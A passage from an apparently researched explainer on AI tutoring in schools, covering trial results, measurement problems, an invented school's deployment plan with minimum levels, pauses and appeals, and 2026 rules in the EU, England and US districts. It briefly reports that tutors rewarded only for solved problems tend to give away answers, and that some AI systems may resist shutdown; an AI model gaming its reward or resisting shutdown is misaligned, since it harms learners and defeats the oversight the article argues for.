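| Plain and guarded chatbots, Turkey | About 1,000 in high school | Four sessions over a semester | Exam marks 17% lower with the plain chatbot; no clear change with the guarded one | Independence, in the sense of working without AI |
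| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,423 in grades 7–8 | 8 weeks | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Gaps: stronger pupils gained more |
| AI choice of practice problems, Taiwan | 770 in high school | 5 months | Programming scores without help up 0.15 standard deviations | Gaps: beginners and pupils at lower-tier schools gained more |
| LearnLM with human supervision, UK | 165 aged 13–15 | 7 weeks | At least as good as human tutors | None |
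| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, Tennessee | About 2,500 in grades 6–8 | 2 years | Maths scores up about 0.06 standard deviations a year | Gaps: no clear difference between groups |
| NUMI with an AI tutor, Tennessee | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | One lesson, test a week later | No clear overall gain | Independence, in the sense of working without AI |
| Chatbot for teachers, Turkey | 2,816 in grades 5–12 | One semester | No significant change in average exam scores | Motivation and confidence fell; scores fell under weaker teachers |
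| Goblins, Arizona | About 6,000 in middle school | One school year | Regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher | Use by English learners and pupils with disabilities |

Several of these trials include some evidence about gaps between pupils, but it is inconclusive. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already better at maths gained more, so the gap widened as the average rose. The Taiwanese trial found the opposite, but its pupils had volunteered for the course, and many had highly educated parents, as The Hechinger Report notes. Walker and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality. Hardly anything is known about which schools get the better tools.

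Research on social and emotional outcomes has grown faster, from three papers in March to 11 in November. Some of it studies products designed to improve well-being, such as Flourish, an app that improved American college students' sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness over six weeks but had no significant effect on depression or anxiety. A maths tutor has a different purpose and may not have the same effects. The reviewers found little evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects pupils' social development, a question Fesler and colleagues had called "largely unexamined" in March.

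Nothing in the table's last column concerns relationships, and at least one trial could hardly have measured them. In the British study of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, the software drafted messages that a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils did at least as well as with human tutors alone. According to *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a Stanford research note, this result raises questions about the value of personal connection. But pupils believed they were always talking to a person, and the researchers randomised each session separately. The same pupil could have a human tutor on Monday and LearnLM on Thursday, so the researchers could not have attributed any trust or distance that grew over the seven weeks to either condition.

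Keeping the groups separate for the whole period would have allowed a comparison. A small American experiment came closer. In it, 22 university students, all novice or intermediate programmers, worked with either an AI assistant or another person. The AI improved their performance while they had it, but not on a test they took alone about a week later. Working with a person was the more positive emotional experience. So small a study of university students can't settle the matter for schools, but it shows that researchers can include a human partner and ask how the work felt.

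### When nobody measured the outcome

The remedial groups in Tennessee had about four to eight pupils and were led by an adult, so they were a likely place for a struggling pupil to get to know a teacher. Once the groups moved to Khan Academy, pupils might have talked to that adult less, or the software might have taken over the exercises and left the adult more time to sit with each pupil. The registered outcomes were maths tests, and a gain of 0.06 standard deviations is consistent with either possibility.

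The trial therefore provides no evidence, for the company or its critics, about whether the tutor harms relationships. Someone who put the chance of harm at one in five beforehand should put it at about the same afterwards. Other evidence could reasonably change that estimate. The Turkish trial with teachers, for instance, is a good reason not to treat steady marks as a sign of steady motivation, although it tested a different kind of tool.

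When researchers measure an outcome and find no significant effect, that does count as evidence, but how much depends on the precision of the estimate. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences in benefit between groups of pupils, but they caution that their data can rule out only large differences.

Classroom trials are often too small to show whether an AI tool helps some pupils more than others, because gaps between groups are harder to measure than averages. Suppose a trial randomises individual pupils and finds an average gain of 0.08 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04. The gain is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the researchers split the pupils into a richer half and a poorer half, the standard error of the difference between the halves' gains is about 0.08, twice as large. Even if richer pupils gained 0.14 and poorer pupils only 0.02, the difference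 of 0.12 would not be statistically significant. To measure the gap as precisely as the average, the trial would need four times as many pupils.

Relationships and motivation would often cost less to study than gaps. A trial that already tests thousands of pupils could add a few questions like those in Chicago's pupil survey and repeat them some months later. Walker and colleagues want future trials to measure motivation, well-being and the quality of interactions between students and educators, as well as learning. *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools*, a chapter from Stanford, proposes judging AI tools by whether they give pupils more access to valuable experiences, including sustained relationships with educators. By that standard, a tutor that raised maths scores by 0.06 standard deviations and gave a teacher ten more minutes with each child would be better than one that only raised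 scores by the same amount. None of the trials in the table could have detected that difference.

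## How should a school deploy these systems?

Schools can't yet learn from classroom trials how an AI tutor will affect their pupils' motivation or relationships with teachers, but many have to decide whether to buy one anyway. Suppose Hollin Bridge, an invented secondary school, is considering an AI maths tutor for its 150 Year 8 pupils, aged 12 and 13. They are in six classes of 25, each with its own maths teacher. The company selling the tutor says in its brochure that pupils who use it for an hour a week master 40 per cent more skills than other pupils.

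### Questions to ask before buying

The head of maths asks what measure the developers trained the tutor to improve. The company answers that they rewarded it when a simulated student solved a similar problem straight after the conversation, and penalised it for giving away the answer. That is fairly reassuring, since tutors rewarded only for a solved problem tend to hand over the solution. But the brochure uses a different measure, "mastery", which means three correct answers in a row inside the program. In Tennessee, a rule that produced many more such streaks led to no clear gain on a test a week later.

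She also asks who the developers trained and tested the tutor on, and for how long. In training, a language model played the pupil and each conversation lasted about ten minutes. The company ran a six-week study with real 13-year-olds, but this was before it added the chat feature. Accelerate cites a finding by EdReports, an American organisation that reviews teaching materials, that evidence for an established product rarely transfers to AI features added later. The head of maths should therefore ask for results from the version on sale, measured by a test that pupils took without the tutor. The results should cover every pupil who had access to the tutor, including those who hardly used it.

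A school should also ask what information the tutoring system doesn't receive. The system receives typed answers, response times and past results, but no data on whether a pupil slept badly, copied from a neighbour or stopped trying after classmates laughed at her. Knowing this helps the school work out which decisions teachers must keep making themselves.

A school also needs to ask about the contract. If the company replaces the underlying language model in November, pupils will be using a tutor that nobody at the school has checked, so Hollin Bridge asks for a month's notice of any such change. It also asks for a copy of its records in case the product disappears. For example, Los Angeles launched a custom AI platform called Ed in March 2024, and it later failed, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026).

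Shen (2025), in *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments*, proposes that schools and governments require independent audits or certificates before they adopt AI products, as other industries require safety checks. A single school has little power to insist on this, but a large district might have enough. A certificate also covers only what the auditor examined. New York City, for example, reviews each tool for data privacy and security, but the review does not yet cover algorithmic bias, effects on equity or instructional effectiveness, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

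### A test the company has not seen

Hollin Bridge writes its own audit test, which the company never sees and which is not used to judge teachers. Pupils take it on paper, without AI, three weeks after they finish a unit. American audits used a second test in the same way to expose score inflation.

One school's audit can't measure small benefits, however. If three classes use the tutor and three don't, with 75 pupils in each group, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of at least √(2/75), or about 0.16 standard deviations. A gain of 0.06, like the one in Tennessee, would be too small to detect. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores would reduce the error, but probably not by enough. The school would get a better estimate of the average benefit from large trials or by pooling its results with other schools.

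The audit is much better at checking the tutor's own reports. Suppose the tutor lists 100 pupils as having mastered adding fractions, but only 60 of them can do it on paper three weeks later. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the gap is far too large to be chance. Some of the other 40 may have forgotten the method and some may never have understood it, but either way their teacher shouldn't plan the next unit around the tutor's list.

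An audit test also becomes less reliable when its questions are reused. Teachers will remember them, and some will start to prepare pupils for them, especially if the head praises the classes that do best. Hollin Bridge therefore writes mostly new questions each time and repeats a few so that it can compare years, though the audit still tests only maths.

### Several measures with minimum levels

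Hollin Bridge next adds the average score of the 30 pupils who started the year furthest behind, and a survey question asking pupils whether their maths teacher notices how they are doing. The invented results below show the danger of combining its measures into a weighted average.

| Measure | Weight | Minimum | Before the tutor | Tutor used daily | Tutor used twice a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
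| Average on the audit test (out of 100) | 0.5 | 58 | 60 | 74 | 64 |
| Average of the 30 pupils furthest behind | 0.3 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Pupils who say their teacher notices how they are doing (%) | 0.2 | 65 | 70 | 50 | 69 |
| Weighted average | | | 56.0 | 59.6 | 58.4 |

Daily use has the highest weighted average, although a fifth of the pupils no longer feel noticed. With these weights, 8 more points on the test are enough to offset a 20-point fall in the survey, a trade-off that nobody at the school discussed. If the survey had a larger weight, offsetting the fall would take a larger gain on the test, but it would still be possible. A minimum survey score prevents this. Daily use fails because its survey score of 50 is below the minimum of 65, and the school chooses to use the tutor twice a week.

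Staff can set each minimum by asking how far a measure would have to fall before they would call the school worse than it is now, regardless of the other scores. They will disagree, and the minimum they choose will be partly arbitrary. Like a pass mark, a minimum also gives nobody a reason to exceed it.

Results can also fall below the minimum by chance. If 150 pupils answer the survey and the true figure is 70 per cent, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 150), or 3.7 points, and the result will fall below 65 about 9 per cent of the time although nothing has changed. If all three measures carry that risk independently, at least one will give a false alarm in about a quarter of reviews. With three reviews a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than half. When a result falls below the minimum, the school should therefore talk to pupils and repeat the question before it cancels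 anything.

Neth notes that machine-learning researchers also use sets of proxies and accepts that these help, but objects that even a set can omit important features that nobody can measure. Minimum levels have the same limit, because they protect only what the school has thought of and can count. The survey question, for example, covers only a small part of what it means for a teacher to know a pupil.

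### Moderate targets

The company's dashboard ranks classes by minutes of use. Hollin Bridge turns the ranking off, asks for 20 to 40 minutes a week, and gives no credit for more. New York City goes further in its high school pilots, where pupils use a maths tutor called Edia for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework.

In the earlier example of skill and care, the stronger school should have stopped early, and Neth also accepts that proxies may be fine for people who don't optimise them too hard. But that school couldn't tell from its scores when to stop. Hollin Bridge's 40-minute limit is a guess, and staff should treat it as one.

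A limit on minutes also leaves the tutor itself unchanged. Its developers may have optimised its reward very hard before the school received it, and a badly trained tutor will teach badly even if students use it for only 30 minutes a week.

### Changing the measure over time

A fixed measure gets worse as people adapt to it, so a school might keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out an ideal version of this strategy. At each step, the proxy includes the two features where extra resources would add the most and the least value, while everything else stays constant.

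For example, suppose one more hour a week would add 1 unit of value if pupils spent it on routine practice, 3 on problem-solving and 5 on talking with their teacher. The school moves an hour from practice to talking and gains about 4 units. It leaves problem-solving alone, estimates all three values again and makes the next move. Under the model's assumptions, repeating this process leads to the best feasible state.

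Neth points out that a school would have to know a lot to follow this procedure. It would have to be able to measure every feature, since any of them might enter the proxy next, and features that nobody can measure are difficult to hold constant. It would also need the figures 1, 3 and 5, which are amounts of overall value, and people use proxies because they can't measure overall value. The proof also relies on compactness, the condition that Neth rejects.

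These criticisms refute the guarantee but not a rougher version of the strategy, and Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent its failure. Each summer, Hollin Bridge asks its maths teachers which measure has become easiest to improve without teaching anything, and replaces or repairs that one. The school can't compare a new measure with last year's results, so it would be unwise to change all of them at once. It should also write down its reasons for each change, so that it can't drop a measure just because it has become embarrassing.

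### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, called "chill optimization". The school uses the best proxy it has, stops if things overall seem to be getting worse, and then looks for a better one. Staff need to know only whether the school is getting better or worse.

It can be hard even to tell whether the tutor is making things worse. Some harm appears late, so pupils who rely on the tutor all year may seem fine until Year 9, when they have to start problems alone. Things may also get worse for other reasons, such as a long-term staff absence or a bad flu season. This strategy can't guarantee that the school will end up better off than it began, because the first few weeks with the tutor may already do harm.

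Hollin Bridge can more easily tell the tutor's effects from other causes if it draws lots to decide which three classes start using the tutor in September and which three start in January. If pupils in all six classes lose interest in maths in November, the tutor is probably not to blame. If only the three classes with the tutor lose interest, the school has better reason to suspect it, though six classes are too few for proof. The school gives the same pupils a short test without AI the following autumn to look for delayed harm.

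Teachers' judgement can also drift towards whatever the dashboard shows. To counter this, each teacher writes two or three sentences about how her class is getting on before she looks at the term's figures. If she has written that her pupils have stopped asking questions, she can't quietly change her mind because their scores went up.

It should be easier to pause the tutor than to restart it, since a mistaken pause does little harm. If the tutor raises scores by 0.06 standard deviations over a 38-week school year, a two-week pause reduces that gain by about 0.003. There have to be exceptions for pupils with disabilities who depend on the software to take part in lessons.

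Neth mentions that people may have legal or institutional reasons to keep using a system after its proxy has failed, and that some AI systems may resist shutdown. For a school, the likelier obstacles to stopping are a three-year contract and a head who has already praised the tutor publicly. Hollin Bridge signs a one-year contract so that it can stop sooner.

### Protecting goods without scoring them

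The survey question about being noticed is useful as a warning, but if teachers' pay depended on it, they would have a reason to talk mostly to the pupils who are easiest to please. The school can instead protect the conditions that allow teachers to care for pupils, without scoring the care itself.

Staff time is the most important of these conditions. A teacher needs 250 minutes every half-term to talk with each of her 25 pupils for ten minutes. If her class uses the tutor for 40 minutes a week, that frees at most 240 minutes over six weeks, which could cover nearly all of the conversations. New York City Public Schools makes a similar case for its pilots, where a teacher can concentrate on one small group while others practise with feedback. But she can't also supervise the practice closely, and supervision may have been responsible for much of the gain in India. Hollin Bridge therefore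 pays a teaching assistant to be in the room. The school puts the conversations on the timetable, and nobody rates what teacher and pupil say.

Teachers also need authority to overrule the tutor. A teacher who knows that a boy's grandmother has just died can give him easier work or take him off the program for a week, even if the tutor recommends otherwise. This authority means little if she has to justify every exception in advance, or if exceptions cause her class to miss its target for minutes on the program. The school should therefore exclude these pupils from the usage figures.

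For decisions that affect a pupil for longer, such as moving her to a lower set, the school should give her the right to reasons and an appeal. Shen argues that grading, placement and discipline must stay under human review, and that policies should set out who is responsible when a system makes a mistake and how people can seek redress. But human review can be a formality. If a deputy head has approved 200 recommendations in a row, the system may be excellent or she may have stopped reading them. The school could check by adding a few plainly wrong recommendations and seeing whether she rejects them.

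At Hollin Bridge, a pupil can ask why she is moving down, and her teacher has to answer in words she can understand. The teacher might say "you can add fractions but you get stuck when the problem is in words", which the pupil can dispute. "The system put you at level 4" does not count as a reason. If she appeals, a teacher who had no part in the decision looks at her written work and listens to her. In England in 2020, most pupils had no comparable way to argue that their grade was wrong.

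### Is unscored judgement accountable?

A sceptical governor might say that this gives teachers unchecked power. Some teachers have favourites, some expect less of poor children, and a school without figures can describe neglect as professional judgement. Parents with time and confidence will use the appeals, while other families won't know they exist. Teachers, who already have too much paperwork, will have to write reasons for things they used to do without thinking.

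Much of this is right, which is why Hollin Bridge keeps the audit test and reports results for the pupils furthest behind, instead of relying on judgement alone. But a teacher can be accountable for her reasons as well as her results. A colleague can read a sample of decisions each term and ask about any that seem odd. The sample should include pupils who did not appeal, since those who most need a second opinion may be least likely to ask for one. The school can also count decisions by pupils' background. If teachers move poorer pupils down more often than others with the same audit scores, somebody has to explain why.

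The burden depends on how much the school asks teachers to write. If each of the six teachers overrules the tutor five times a week and spends a minute noting each case, the department spends half an hour a week on it. Full written reasons might take 15 minutes, so the school requires them only for lasting decisions. Writing reasons for twenty such decisions a year would take five hours. The conversations with pupils take far more time, at 25 hours every half-term, but they are part of teaching, and the school would have to pay for that time whether or not it bought a tutor.

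Unscored judgement will still sometimes be unfair without anyone noticing. The same is true of scores, as Wisconsin's risk ratings showed, and a pupil can at least ask a teacher to reconsider. The governor's objection is a good reason to keep some figures, but a weak reason to require a score for everything.

### The rules in December 2026

A school's legal duties depend on where it is. The European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in schools since February 2025. The ban applies to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a pupil's face or voice. A company can't use webcams to detect boredom in class, but the ban doesn't cover tutoring software that responds to a pupil who types "I hate this".

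The Act also treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, which means that developers must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes these as uses that may determine a person's access to education or the course of her working life, and gives exam scoring as an example. The law's own list also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used only to steer a pupil's learning. A tutor that estimates mastery to choose the next exercise could therefore count as high-risk even if it never marks exams.

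The high-risk rules for education were due to apply from August 2026, but a change to the law this year postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. Until the rules apply, a European school that wants these protections will have to write many of them into its contracts.

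In England, the Department for Education publishes *Generative AI: product safety standards*, mainly for developers and suppliers. The first version, in January 2025, covered topics such as filtering, monitoring, security and privacy. A revision in January 2026 added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. An English school can ask a company to explain in writing how its tutor meets each standard, though even a good answer would not show that pupils learn more with the tutor.

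US federal guidance mostly covers funding and principles. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools that they may spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, if they follow existing law, and that educators should lead the use of AI. The letter set no product standard for AI tutors. Federal privacy laws also apply, including one that protects personal information collected online from children under 13. States and school districts make most other decisions, and the largest districts have made very different ones.

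### New York, Los Angeles and Miami

New York City has banned generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade in 2026–27. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). At most 50,000 high school students may take part in five supervised pilots. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but nobody may use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or deciding on placement, promotion or graduation. Pupils with disabilities keep their assistive technology. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that it was still unclear, days before term began, which tools the ban covered.

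Los Angeles went further and barred all its students from using generative AI for the year while it reviews safeguards. Before that, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The decision surprised parents and even the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). People who welcome the pause can still object to the surprise, because a district owes families its reasons for withdrawing a system as well as for introducing one.

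Miami-Dade, the third-largest district in the country, chose wide access. In May 2025, WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025) reported that the district had trained more than 1,000 educators and was beginning to give Google's chatbots to over 105,000 high school students. In one lesson, students asked Gemini to speak as President Kennedy and then judged the result against speeches they had studied. This is a good use of a chatbot because the students did the judging. But the board did not order district-wide guidelines, with tiers for how much AI students may use on an assignment, until that August, according to WLRN's *AI in schools* (2025). In February 2026, Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) announced free SAT practice exams through Gemini for every high school student. These may help students who can't afford a private course, though they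 also put the chatbot to use preparing students for a high-stakes test.

No strong evidence yet shows which district is right. A ban protects time with teachers and classmates, but it gives up whatever a good tutor could do for a child with nobody to help her, and it can't stop her from using a chatbot at home. Wide access offers help to more pupils but exposes them all to any unmeasured harm. New York promises recommendations in April 2027 and is still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Schools have to apply to join, so keen schools will probably be over-represented. If more classes apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and learn much more.

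Google's recent decisions show that a district may not fully control how it uses AI. *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that Guided Learning, which is meant to take students through a lesson instead of doing their work, will become the default chatbot in Google Classroom. But Google also said that it would not let schools use its search engine unless they opt in to AI, and Los Angeles was reviewing its response in November, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). The right to stop an AI system is much less useful if exercising it means losing something that every class needs. Before it signs a contract, Hollin Bridge checks that it can switch off the tutor and keep everything else.

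### The school's one-page plan

Hollin Bridge buys the tutor for one year and gives every parent and teacher the same page.

Our purpose is for pupils to understand maths well enough to use it without help, and to be known by their teacher. The minutes and "mastery" shown on the dashboard are not goals.

| What we check | When | Minimum level |
|---|---|---|
| Average on our own paper test | November, February and June | 58 out of 100 |
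| Average on that test for the 30 pupils furthest behind | November, February and June | 38 out of 100 |
| Pupils who say their maths teacher notices how they are doing | November, February and June | 65% |
| Pupils listed as having mastered a skill who can use it on paper three weeks later | After each unit | 75% |

Pupils use the tutor in class for 20 to 40 minutes a week. Three randomly chosen classes start in September, and the others start in January.

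**What we protect without scoring.** Every pupil has ten minutes with her maths teacher each half-term. The tutor does not decide grades or sets.

Teachers write down their own view of their classes before each review. If a result is below its minimum, the head of maths talks to pupils and repeats the check within two weeks. If the result is still too low, she pauses the AI tutor. We test the same pupils again without AI in the autumn of Year 9.

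Any maths teacher may take a pupil or a class off the tutoring system the same day. If two teachers ask, the head of maths must pause it for the whole year group for two weeks, and only the governors can restart it after a second pause. Pupils and parents may ask for the reasons for any decision and appeal to the deputy head, who replies within ten school days. The contract ends in July unless the governors vote to renew it.
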